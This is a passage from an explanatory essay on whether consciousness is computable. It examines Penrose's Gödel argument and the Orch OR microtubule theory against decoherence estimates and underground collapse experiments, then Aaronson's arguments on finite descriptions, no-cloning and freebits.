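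Lucas tries to connect Gödel's theorem to consciousness through self-consciousness. He argues that giving a machine a Gödel statement means asking it about its own abilities, and that it can take its own performance into account only if somebody adds a new part, which makes it a different machine. He thinks a conscious being can reflect on itself without any extra part. But an ordinary program can also contain and use a complete description of itself. Gödel's theorem limits what such a program can prove about itself, which does not show whether the program is aware of anything.

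It is also doubtful that an uncomputable ability would explain consciousness. Aaronson asks why, if it feels like nothing to be an ordinary Turing machine, it would feel like something to be one with access to the answers to the halting problem. He compares giving a brain such an ability to giving it a big hardware upgrade.

Penrose needs more than this upgrade. The reasoning about procedure A also works for machines that have the answers to the halting problem, since such machines have a halting problem of their own that they cannot solve. It also works for machines that can solve that problem, and so on. Penrose accepts that his missing physical theory must therefore go beyond all these machines, and concludes that understanding is "something very mysterious". A critic could take the same result as a reason to suspect the argument, because the argument would show that our understanding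 exceeds almost any exactly described process, computable or not.

Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate the brain's physical action, to produce awareness, and to explain awareness. Someone could hold that computation is enough to simulate the brain and to produce awareness, but deny that any physical theory explains why awareness arises. Chalmers adds that quantum processes are no better than computations at explaining why there is an inner life.

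Penrose partly accepts the distinction, but thinks it matters more to philosophers than to scientists, who usually try to explain something with a theory that can in principle simulate it mathematically. He does not claim that the correct physical theory would by itself solve the mystery of mind. He hopes the new physics will be so unlike today's that consciousness no longer seems so foreign to it.

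## What physical process did Penrose propose, and what do the experiments show?

Penrose looks for the missing physics in an unsolved problem of quantum mechanics. An electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines alternatives such as being here and being there. The Schrödinger equation determines exactly how this state changes until someone measures the electron. The instrument then shows one of the alternatives, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists call the sudden change to a single alternative the collapse of the superposition.

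The two rules conflict because instruments are also made of electrons and atomic nuclei. If the Schrödinger equation applies to them too, an instrument should end up in a superposition of showing "here" and showing "there". Erwin Schrödinger illustrated the absurdity with a cat whose life depends on a single radioactive atom. His equation implies that the cat would be both dead and alive until somebody looked.

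*Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) describes several explanations for why a measurement finds only one of the alternatives in a superposition. Some physicists regard collapse as a change in what the observer knows, and others believe that both alternatives happen, in separate universes. Many appeal to decoherence, in which a superposition becomes so entangled with its surroundings that nobody can detect it any more. Hameroff and Penrose reply that decoherence is useful for calculating but doesn't explain why only one alternative is left. Penrose instead proposes objective reduction, in which collapse is a physical event that is caused by gravity and needs no observer.

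### Gravity and the lifetime of a superposition

In general relativity, every mass curves the spacetime around it, so a stone in a superposition of two places would require a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. Penrose argues that there is then no exact way to define how the combined state changes with time. He concludes that the superposition is unstable, and that the more the two spacetimes differ, the sooner one of them disappears.

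He estimates the average lifetime τ of the superposition as

τ ≈ ħ/E_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^(−34) joule-seconds. E_G measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. If they are the same object in two positions, E_G is the energy it would take to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity, starting from exactly the same place. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached a similar formula earlier by a different route.

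For a lifetime of 25 milliseconds, the formula gives

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10^(−34))/0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10^(−33) joules.

This is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. However, E_G only sets the lifetime τ in the formula, so it is not a supply of energy that has to exceed the thermal energy. Hameroff and Penrose say that an isolated electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more, while a superposition of a 10 kg cat would collapse in far less than 10^(−43) seconds. As with radioactive atoms, τ is an average, and in the present version of the theory each collapse happens at a random moment.

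### Hameroff's microtubules

*The Emperor's New Mind* gave no detailed account of where in the brain such collapses might matter. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, read the book and suggested microtubules. These are hollow tubes, about 25 nanometres wide, that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for moving cargo inside them. Their walls consist of the protein tubulin, usually in 13 columns, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff had already proposed that microtubules process information, with each tubulin switching states under the influence of its neighbours.

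In the 1990s the two men combined their ideas into a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. According to the theory, a moment of experience comes about as follows:

1. Each tubulin can be in one of two states or in a superposition of both. In early versions the states were two shapes of the protein. Hameroff and Penrose now prefer two orientations of the electric or magnetic dipoles in its electron clouds.
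2. While neurons are adding up their incoming signals, the superposition spreads over many tubulins in many neurons and carries out a quantum computation.
3. After a time of about τ, the whole superposition collapses, and every tubulin ends up in a definite state.
4. These states influence whether the neurons fire. The collapse itself is a moment of conscious experience.

Hameroff and Penrose think that every collapse in nature involves a tiny element of "proto-conscious" experience. For actual consciousness, the superposition has to be "orchestrated", meaning it carries organised information and can integrate it. It also has to stay isolated from its random surroundings until it reaches the threshold. Their theory reverses an older idea, held for a time by the physicist Eugene Wigner, that consciousness causes collapse.

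The 25-millisecond figure comes from electrical activity that often accompanies consciousness, in which large groups of neurons oscillate together about 40 times a second. On this version of Orch OR, a person has about 40 conscious moments a second.

The lifetime also determines how many tubulins must take part. Almost all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, and Hameroff and Penrose assume that each nucleus is in a superposition of two positions about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, which is the radius of a carbon nucleus. A carbon nucleus of mass m and radius r contributes roughly Gm²/r, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where G is the gravitational constant. Reaching 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. Each tubulin has several thousand nuclei, so this comes to tens of billions of tubulins. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, gives Hameroff and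 Penrose's result as about 2 × 10¹⁰. If one in a thousand of a neuron's tubulins takes part, the superposition extends over 20,000 neurons.

To support position C, Orch OR has to establish four things, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Suitable quantum effects occur in microtubules.
2. These effects change what neurons do.
3. They matter to consciousness.
4. They are not computable.

It also needs gravity to cause collapse, which physicists can investigate without involving brains at all.

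### How long could a superposition last in a brain?

Engineers usually have to cool quantum computers to extremely low temperatures because contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, but a brain is warm and wet. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) gives the example of a small grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain ends the superposition for all practical purposes, because the molecule's later path depends on where the grain was.

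Tegmark first applied this reasoning to a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions move through its membrane, so in the superposition each ion is both inside and outside the cell, at positions about 10 nanometres apart. Collisions with other ions or water molecules would destroy this superposition in about 10^(−20) seconds. Even without collisions, the electric force from the nearest ion would destroy it in about 10^(−19) seconds.

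A kink is a small region of electric charge that travels along a microtubule. Tegmark considered a kink in a superposition of two places further apart than the tube is wide. He ignored collisions with water, in case the water around a microtubule is unusually ordered, and counted only the force from the nearest ion. The superposition would still last only about 10^(−13) seconds. Since thinking and speaking take hundredths of a second or longer, he concluded that the brain processes behind them are classical.

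Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. They agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but say that Orch OR doesn't require this. They also point out that the theory involves superposed tubulins, not superposed kinks. Each tubulin's nuclei are in two positions a few femtometres apart (a femtometre is 10^(−15) metres), which is about a ten-millionth of the separation Tegmark assumed. They also treat a tubulin as an electric dipole instead of a single charge, and account for how water weakens electric forces. With these changes, the superposition lasts between 10^(−5) and 10^(−4) seconds.

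That is still too short for Orch OR, so they add another mechanism. The protein actin can form a gel around bundles of microtubules, and the gel might order the water and keep disturbances further away. They calculate that this would lengthen the time to between 10 and 100 milliseconds, a range that includes the 25 milliseconds Orch OR needs.

| Calculation | What is in a superposition | Separation | Estimated duration |
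|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Neuron firing and not firing | 10 nanometres | 10^(−20) to 10^(−19) seconds |
| Tegmark | Kink on a microtubule | More than 24 nanometres | 10^(−13) seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues | States of tubulin | A few femtometres | 10^(−5) to 10^(−4) seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues | States of tubulin, with actin gel | A few femtometres | 10^(−2) to 10^(−1) seconds |

Most of the difference comes from the separation, which is ten million times smaller in the reply. The duration is inversely proportional to the separation in both calculations, so this change accounts for seven of the eight or nine powers of ten between 10^(−13) seconds and the estimate without gel. The correction seems fair, since Hameroff and Penrose had not proposed Tegmark's kink. But the reply uses the dipole moment of a single tubulin, while Orch OR requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in one entangled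 state. Such a state would normally be much more fragile, because a disturbance to any one tubulin can reveal which state they are all in.

Hagan and colleagues also object to Tegmark's formula because it implies that superpositions break down faster at lower temperatures, whereas physicists find that cooling protects them. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 preprint, replies that this criticism rests on a mistake about the temperature regime. Even if the formula fails near absolute zero, it may still be roughly right at 37 °C.

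Tegmark also argues that, whatever the details of microtubules, any hidden system in the brain with very long-lasting superpositions would lose them as soon as it interacted with neurons, which lose their own almost immediately. In Orch OR, the actin gel is meant to solve this problem by alternating with a liquid phase. The gel isolates the microtubules, which then exchange signals with the rest of the neuron when it turns liquid. Such cycles occur in neurons, and experimenters have linked them to the release of chemical signals, but this does not show that the gel protects a quantum state.

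### The search for radiation under a mountain

The most direct way to test Penrose's formula would be to put a fairly heavy object in a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) calculates that the superposition of a 10⁻¹² kilogram mirror would collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. Nobody has yet isolated anything so heavy for so long. Experimenters have put rubidium atoms in superpositions half a metre wide, but each atom has a mass of only about 10⁻²⁵ kilograms. They have also put around 10¹⁶ carbon atoms in a collective superposition of vibrations, but it lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds.

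Donadi and colleagues therefore looked for a side effect of collapse. Penrose's formula gives the lifetime of a superposition but does not describe the collapse itself. Diósi had supplied an equation that does, in which random collapses keep giving every particle tiny pushes. Charged particles emit radiation when they accelerate, so if Diósi's equation is right, all ordinary matter should emit very faint radiation, whether or not anyone has put it in a superposition.

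The strength of the glow depends on a length called R₀. If all of a particle's mass were at a single point, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly, so the theory has to spread the mass over a small region of size R₀. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. Diósi's later versions leave R₀ to be determined by experiment. Penrose instead suggested using the spread in position that quantum mechanics already gives each nucleus, which is about 5 × 10^(−12) metres for the germanium in this experiment. Donadi and colleagues call the theory with Penrose's value the natural parameter-free version.

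The experiment used a germanium crystal 8 centimetres long and 8 centimetres across as both a source of radiation and the detector. Copper and lead shielded the crystal, which was deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock reduces cosmic rays by a factor of almost a million. The detector collected data for about 62 days in 2014 and 2015. Between 1,000 and 3,800 kiloelectronvolts, it recorded 576 events, while a simulation of the known radioactive background gave 506.

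In this set-up, the number of additional events that Diósi's equation predicts is about

(1.8 × 10^(−29))/R₀³,

with R₀ in metres. For Penrose's value this comes to roughly 144,000. Even if collapse caused all 70 of the events above the simulated background, the prediction would be about 2,000 times too high. Donadi and colleagues concluded, with 95% probability, that R₀ is larger than 5.4 × 10^(−11) metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

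Two other detectors have since raised this limit. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) compares the three results after converting them to the same definition of E_G, because physicists' definitions differ by a constant factor.

| Experiment | Material | Photon energies (kiloelectronvolts) | Smallest R₀ still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
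| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium | 1,000–3,800 | 5.4 × 10^(−11) metres |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | Germanium | 19–100 | 8.7 × 10^(−11) metres |
| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon | 1–140 | 4.5 × 10^(−10) metres |

Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and several members of the original team, warn against reading too much into these limits. The experiments exclude the combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's value for R₀. They have not tested the formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G by itself, because it doesn't predict any radiation. They also don't exclude Diósi's equation if R₀ is above the newest limit, and the limits would be weaker if the random pushes contained fewer high frequencies.

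McQueen goes further and says that nobody ever advocated the variant of Orch OR that these results refute. Penrose's collapses are instantaneous, unlike Diósi's gradual ones. Penrose also thinks that a collapse acts retroactively, so that afterwards the particle has always been roughly where it ends up. It therefore never receives the sudden push that would make it radiate. McQueen admits that this idea still lacks an exact mathematical formulation.

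Hameroff and Penrose also have a little more trouble distancing their proposal from Diósi's than McQueen suggests. In 2014 they compared the timing of collapse to radioactive decay, and Donadi and colleagues derive their equation from the formula for τ and the assumption that collapses occur at random in this way. Retroactive collapse might avoid the derivation, but no experiment can test whether it does until somebody writes down an equation for it.

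### Too many tubulins

In 2022 Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues worked out what the Gran Sasso limit would mean for Orch OR. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) describes two cases they considered, both using Diósi's equation.

In one case, the nuclei in each tubulin are in two positions separated by a distance s of a few femtometres, as Hameroff and Penrose assume. If R₀ is much larger than s, the two arrangements of mass almost completely overlap, and each nucleus contributes an energy of only about Gm²s²/R₀³. At the Gran Sasso limit, this energy is around 10^(−60) joules, compared with 10^(−47) in the earlier calculation. Reaching the threshold in 25 milliseconds would then take about 4 × 10²³ tubulins, but the whole brain has only about 10²⁰.

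This calculation also reveals a problem that doesn't depend on the underground data. The number of tubulins needed grows in proportion to R₀³, so with Penrose's value for germanium it would still be about 3 × 10²⁰, three times as many as the brain contains. The position of a nucleus should, if anything, be more spread out in a warm protein than in cold germanium. Hameroff and Penrose reach 2 × 10¹⁰ only because they use the radius of a nucleus rather than the much larger spread in its position. They would have to explain why the radius is the right value for a brain.

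In the other case, each tubulin as a whole is in two positions about 3 nanometres apart. About 10¹² tubulins, a small fraction of the brain, would then be enough. But they would have to stay in a single quantum state for 25 milliseconds, which Derakhshani and colleagues note is far beyond anything experimenters have achieved with large molecules or small mechanical devices.

The larger separation would also undo most of the reply to Tegmark. Three nanometres is about a million times the few femtometres Hagan and colleagues assumed, so by their formula the superposition would last about a millionth as long. Even with the actin gel, that is at most about 10^(−7) seconds. The separation must therefore be small for the superposition to survive decoherence but large for it to collapse in time, at least if Diósi's equation is right. Derakhshani and colleagues call Orch OR highly implausible in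 this form but say a more sophisticated account of collapse might make it more plausible.

### Light and conductance in microtubules

From 2009, Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan looked for quantum effects in microtubules themselves by applying alternating currents to single ones. Hameroff and Penrose report that microtubules are normally very good insulators but became highly conductive at certain frequencies, such as around 8.9 megahertz. The conductance also rose with the microtubule's length. They regard these results as clear evidence of coherent quantum states at brain temperature. But a resonance in conductance could have other causes, and it doesn't show a superposition shared by billions of tubulins.

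More recent experiments use light. Gregory Scholes and Aarat Kalra at Princeton excited molecules in tubulin with lasers and found that the energy travelled further along microtubules than they had expected. Anaesthetics reduced this effect. Jack Tuszyński, who co-wrote the reply to Tegmark, worked on experiments in which anaesthetics shortened the time microtubules took to re-emit absorbed light. In 2024 another group reported superradiance in large networks of tryptophan, an amino acid that tubulin contains. In superradiance, many molecules emit light together and therefore faster than they would separately.

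Superradiance is a real quantum effect, and it survives in large, warm protein structures. But these ultraviolet excitations normally fade within billionths of a second, far less than 25 milliseconds, and the experimenters produced them with a light source that isn't present inside the skull. Tuszyński himself has said that the light experiments can't yet be interpreted physiologically. New Scientist (2024) describes the evidence for lasting quantum states in the brain, and for an effect of anaesthetics on them, as tentative.

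It is even less clear that such effects change what neurons do. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from the brains of awake animals, in which the voltage at which a neuron fires varied much more from one firing to the next than the standard model of the neuron predicts. They suggest that processes in microtubules cause the difference. That is possible, but the recordings didn't measure microtubules, so they show only that the model is missing something. Microtubules do affect neurons by carrying materials to synapses, but this doesn't require a superposition.

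### Anaesthetised tadpoles and rats

Hameroff's interest in anaesthetics is understandable, because they remove consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues. If they did this by disturbing quantum states in microtubules, that would be evidence that those states matter to consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose's preferred example is an experiment in which tadpoles received anthracene, a fluorescent anaesthetic. The fluorescence showed where the anthracene went, and the results suggested that its effect on microtubules helped to stop the tadpoles moving.

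In 2024 the neuroscientist Michael Wiest and his colleagues tested the connection in rats. They gave the rats the drug epothilone B, which binds to and stabilises microtubules, and then exposed the animals to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. They considered a rat unconscious when it could no longer turn itself the right way up. Rats took longer to lose this reflex with the drug than without it.

Orch OR predicts this delay if the drug makes it harder for the gas to disturb microtubules. Finding no delay would have counted against this prediction, but the result doesn't show that anything quantum was involved. A drug that stabilises microtubules might also affect transport within neurons or the working of synapses, and either could change how quickly an animal responds to the gas. The experimenters also had to infer loss of consciousness from a reflex. Anaesthetics have many possible targets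 besides microtubules. One study found that halothane, another anaesthetic gas, binds to about three dozen proteins besides tubulin.

In a 2025 review, Wiest argued that the experiments together support a quantum basis for consciousness in microtubules. He thinks an entangled state could also explain how different sights, sounds and feelings belong to a single experience. Combining evidence is reasonable if each experiment makes the same explanation more likely, but the light experiments provide evidence of brief quantum effects outside living brains, while the rat experiment provides evidence that microtubules affect anaesthesia. Neither shows that the quantum effects influence anaesthesia. A better test would change a quantum property of a drug while changing its ordinary chemistry as little as possible.

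*Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) considers Penrose's account of collapse still plausible because it involves no radiation. But it finds a large conceptual gap between quantum effects in microtubules and phenomena such as perception and self-awareness.

### The choice that no computer could calculate

If these experiments had shown, as Hameroff hoped, that superpositions in microtubules control neurons and disappear under anaesthesia, that would have been a major discovery. But it would not have supported position C, because ordinary quantum processes are computable. For example, theorists had predicted the superradiance effect by calculation before anyone measured it.

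Collapse alone does not change this. Diósi's equation describes how the probabilities change, and a computer can solve it. In Penrose's version, an ordinary calculation gives E_G from two distributions of mass, and the timing of the collapse is random. So even if the tiny mirror's superposition disappeared after exactly the predicted time, the experiment would confirm a computable formula.

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem also requires a non-computable process. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the choice of which alternative survives a collapse might be neither random nor computable, but they give no rule for that choice, and there is no experimental evidence for the suggestion. This suggestion is the only part of Orch OR that distinguishes position C from the view that brains are quantum computers with some random events.

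Isolation also matters because, as Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge, surroundings that take part in a collapse add randomness that would completely mask any noncomputable influence on the choice. The dispute over decoherence can therefore weaken position C more than support it. If Tegmark's conclusion is right, the proposed influence could not have any effect in a brain. If Hagan and colleagues are right, it could have an effect, but that gives no reason to think it exists.

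Physicists could in principle look for such an influence by preparing the same superposition many times, keeping it isolated until it collapsed, and checking whether the results followed a pattern that standard quantum mechanics doesn't allow. Finding one would overturn the idea that the choice is random. But any finite list of results is computable, so physicists could conclude that the pattern was noncomputable only if a well-tested law implied it, and Penrose has not proposed such a law.

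### Experience without collapse

A different quantum theory shows that the first three claims about microtubules, or something like them, could be true even if the last is false. In 2024 Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's work on quantum computing, and colleagues including the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed that conscious experience arises when a superposition forms, whereas in Orch OR it arises when one ends. They suggest that the superposition's structure determines what the experience is like, and that entanglement makes it a single experience.

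They also propose ways to test the idea. One is to check whether isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, differ in their strength as anaesthetics. Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry, but some have a nuclear spin and others don't, so a clear difference in strength would be hard to explain without quantum effects. A much more ambitious suggestion is to entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and see whether the person's experience becomes richer.

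The underground experiments have little bearing on this theory, since it doesn't need gravity to cause collapse. Decoherence is still a problem, because a superposition involving many parts of the brain would have to last long enough to matter. The theory also has to explain why only some superpositions count as conscious in any familiar sense, since superpositions form constantly in all matter.

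In Neven's proposal, the process behind experience follows the Schrödinger equation, so it could be computable. An ordinary computer could correctly calculate how a superposition in a brain forms and changes without having a superposition of that kind in its own circuits. The simulation would then lack that experience, which is a version of position B. A quantum computer running a similar process might have the experience, because it would contain an actual superposition.

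## Could a brain lack a complete finite description?

A computer that simulates a brain needs a description of that brain to start from, even if every law the brain obeys is computable. In Neven's proposal, for example, an ordinary computer could follow the superposition behind an experience only if somebody supplied its starting state. People who doubt that this is possible make three different claims:

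- No complete finite description of a brain exists.
- A finite description exists, but nobody can obtain it.
- Somebody could obtain one, but running it on a computer would not be enough for consciousness.

If a brain had no finite description, even to limited precision, no computer could simulate it, and position C would be right. If a description existed but nobody could obtain it, a computer could still simulate brains in general, though perhaps not a particular person's. Anyone who thinks running an accurate description would not be enough for consciousness holds a version of position B.

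### Counting possible lives

Aaronson, in *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, argues that only finitely many human lives are possible. He wrote the piece in about 1998, and in 2001 he added that he didn't know how much he still agreed with it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can live longer than some number of seconds, T.
2. Each second contains at most some number K of moments that make a difference to a brain. Neurons fire at most about once a millisecond, so K is probably less than 1,000.
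3. At each moment, the brain can receive one of A possible inputs from the senses and send out one of B possible outputs to the muscles.
4. Each moment therefore has at most AB possibilities, and a life of KT moments has at most (AB)^(KT).

To be safe, Aaronson sets both K and T at 10^1000, which allows for lives of more than 10^992 years. The result is enormous but still finite. To see how the formula works, suppose a creature lives for three moments, and at each one it senses light or dark and then moves or stays still. A and B are both 2, so it has (2 × 2)³ = 64 possible lives.

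Aaronson adds that the argument doesn't depend on how consciousness works, since even an immaterial soul would be choosing from a finite set. It does depend on A and B being finite. Nerve signals can arrive at any instant, so the possible inputs form a continuous range. To get a finite number, we have to treat inputs as identical when their signals differ only slightly in timing. That seems reasonable if the difference is too small to matter in a noisy brain.

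But the formula covers only a brain's inputs and outputs, not what the person feels. Two people might receive the same inputs and behave the same way while having different experiences, and the argument doesn't limit how many such differences there could be. It shows that human behaviour has a finite description, which is less than Aaronson's title suggests.

### A table that answers every question

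If there are only finitely many possible lives, the table of answers that Maudlin used against position C could cover everything a particular person would do and still be finite. The creature that lives for three moments needs a table with 14 rows: two for what it might have sensed by the first moment, four by the second and eight by the third. Aaronson imagines a table that holds a person's response to every question anyone could ask within a million years, and it could also include the person's voice, gestures and facial expressions.

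Penrose's objection to such tables is that another computer could just as well contain a list of false theorems, and we couldn't tell from either machine which one to trust. Aaronson suggests that Penrose might really mean that a table could imitate Winston Churchill but no program small enough to fit in the universe could. If a typed conversation has 1,000 characters and each can be any of 30 symbols, there are 30^1000, or about 10^1477, possible conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Whether a small enough program exists is a reasonable question, but it isn't about what Turing machines can calculate. Gödel's theorem doesn't help to answer it, and Aaronson doubts that anyone could prove that no such program exists.

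The philosopher Ned Block used a table like this in 1981 to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't require intelligence. His machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers who chose the lines did all the thinking.

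Block's argument is about intelligence, but it is at least as persuasive for experience. Someone could tell the machine about a bereavement and receive a kind and thoughtful answer, although the machine had only found a row in a table. This is a problem for functionalists who care only about matching inputs with outputs. Those who care about the procedure can agree with Block, because looking up an answer is a different procedure from working one out.

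In Cerullo's interview *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation*, Aaronson describes a conjecture that would make Block's machine less important. Any program that imitated a person without growing to an impossible size might need memories and internal representations of concepts, organised in a vaguely brain-like way. Some people think such a program would be conscious for the same reasons a brain is. Aaronson finds the idea fascinating but hasn't decided whether he believes it.

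### How many bits fit in a brain?

The table describes a person's behaviour and leaves out the physical state of the brain, which might still need infinitely many digits. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information any object can contain. If the object fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, the number of bits is at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2),

where c is the speed of light. E includes the energy of the object's mass, so E = mc² and the limit becomes 2πRmc/(ħ ln 2). For a brain of 1.5 kilograms that fits in a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, this gives

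I ≈ (2π × 0.067 × 1.5 × 3.0 × 10^8)/(1.05 × 10^(−34) × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

A brain could then be in at most 2^(2.6 × 10^42) states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty. The true number is probably far smaller. The same mass of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 6 × 10^26 bits, which is roughly the information needed to specify the exact arrangement of its molecules.

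Bekenstein argued that if an object held more information than the limit allows, someone could lower it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy of the universe, which would break the second law of thermodynamics as physicists extend it to black holes. The bound assumes that this extended law is true, that the object's own gravity is weak, and that the object is isolated. A brain's gravity is weak, but blood, heat and nerve signals constantly enter and leave the brain, so a description of its future would have to include them. In 2008 the physicist Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound within quantum field theory, but nobody has tested the bound on anything like a brain.

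Even with the bound, an exact description can be infinite. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and its general state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The number α can have endless digits and might even be uncomputable. But those digits matter much less than they would in a chaotic system. If the computer's version of the state differs from the true one by a small angle θ, the probability of any measurement result differs by at most sin θ. The Schrödinger equation keeps this angle constant, so the error doesn't grow over time.

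So if Bekenstein is right, a brain has a finite description to any required precision. This is a problem for position C, because some program can always reproduce what a system with finitely many distinguishable states does over a finite time. The program can contain a table of what each state leads to. Penrose could again reply that a table explains nothing, or that Bekenstein's bound will fail in the new physics he hopes for. The second reply would require new physics for how much information a brain can hold as well as for how its state changes.

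### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

Even if a finite description exists, the laws of physics may prevent anyone from reading it. Measuring a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1 and usually destroys the original values of α and β. An experimenter could estimate α and β by measuring thousands of copies of the qubit, but quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to make those copies.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives a short proof of this no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank qubit that starts as |0⟩. It would have to copy the two basic states correctly:

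|0⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a superposition of two inputs leads to the same superposition of the two outputs. So the machine must also do this:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ → α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two real copies would be in a different state:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two results match only if α or β is zero, in which case the qubit wasn't in a superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. So no machine can copy every qubit.

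The theorem still allows many kinds of copying. Cells can copy DNA and laptops can copy files because each piece of information is in one of a few clearly distinct states. Anyone who already knows α and β can prepare as many identical qubits as they like. Imperfect copying is also possible. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery designed a machine that turns any qubit into two, each with a 5/6 chance of passing a test for the original state.

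A quantum state can also move from one place to another if the original disappears. Penrose opened *The Emperor's New Mind* with a machine that scans a traveller, sends the information to another planet and builds a duplicate there. If the original traveller survives, two people seem to have an equal claim to be her. *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain* (Gidney, 2016) describes a popular science video's reply that if your identity depends on quantum information, nobody can duplicate you, because such information can move but can't be copied.

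When a water molecule bumps into a protein in your brain, it changes the quantum states of both. This happens countless times while you read a sentence, and you are still the same person afterward. So being the same person can't depend on keeping an exact quantum state, although a defender of the reply could say that it depends on the state's unbroken history.

### Freebits

Aaronson suggests, more specifically, that some of the unreadable details that influence a brain may be qubits that have been in unknown states since the beginning of the universe. He calls these qubits freebits. For instance, a photon left over from the early universe might hit a molecule near a sodium channel in a neuron. The channel opens slightly earlier, the neuron fires, the difference spreads, and the person eventually moves her left hand instead of her right.

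This differs from ordinary quantum chance, where a physicist who knows how an atom was prepared can calculate the probability that it will decay in the next hour. Nobody prepared a freebit, so according to Aaronson nobody can calculate even the probabilities of what the person will do. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from risks without them. The qubits have to go back to the beginning of the universe because otherwise anyone who knew the complete quantum state of the person's surroundings at some later time could use it to predict and copy her.

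Aaronson leaves open whether freebits influence brains. He thinks the answer depends on whether the brain has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This would be a level of description, perhaps listing the neurons, their connections and the approximate strengths of their synapses, that contains everything relevant to the person. The molecules underneath would affect this level only as a source of noise. If the brain has such a level, a sufficiently advanced scanner could copy it and ignore the noise, just as one can copy a file without copying the atoms of the hard disk.

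Cerullo argues from neuroscience that memory and personality seem to depend on the connections between neurons, which classical physics can describe completely. Aaronson agrees that long-term memories are probably classical information that a scanner could read without damaging the brain. But he replies that neuroscientists treat the firing of a neuron as partly random because of molecular events they don't try to follow, and that these events could eventually affect a decision. He doesn't know whether they matter to who a person is.

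He also suggests a test in which a machine scans a person's brain and predicts which finger she will move three seconds later. Reliable success would show that freebits have no noticeable influence on that kind of choice. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the scanner might be too crude or the choice might depend on ordinary thermal noise.

Freebits give no support to position C. Aaronson says they don't let a brain solve uncomputable problems, and he still accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis. He says he could simulate a brain atom by atom if he had a big enough computer and the right starting conditions, but if freebits exist, nobody can give him those conditions for a particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith raise a similar objection, but they emphasise the complexity of brains, while Aaronson points to a law of physics that would stop even a perfect engineer.

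Someone without the freebits could still build a very similar brain. Aaronson expects it to pass for the original in most situations but to differ in some. He leaves open whether it would be conscious. So uncopyable details might protect a person from duplication without making artificial consciousness harder to create.

Unpredictability also can't be enough for a mind, since storms may amplify freebits too. Aaronson discusses a digital program that takes its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. This makes the whole system as unpredictable as the gerbil, but we would hardly say that the program had gained anything important. He answers that an engineer could unplug the gerbil and copy the program, whereas a brain might have no clean division between its intelligent part and its unpredictable part. That would be a real difference, but whether brains lack such a division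 is the same unanswered question about the digital level.

### Taking part in the arrow of time

In his 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson suggested that a conscious system might have to do more than carry out the right computation. It might also have to "fully participate" in the arrow of time, by repeatedly amplifying microscopic details that nobody has recorded since the early universe into large, irreversible effects.

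This would exclude several candidates for consciousness that seem troubling. The table of answers doesn't amplify anything, and neither does a simulation that people carry out by passing slips of paper. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance from random particles, probably in the distant future, and has false memories. It would lack the right connection with the early universe. If an experimenter held a person in a controlled superposition and then returned her to her original state, she would not have been conscious during the experiment, because nothing irreversible would have happened to her.

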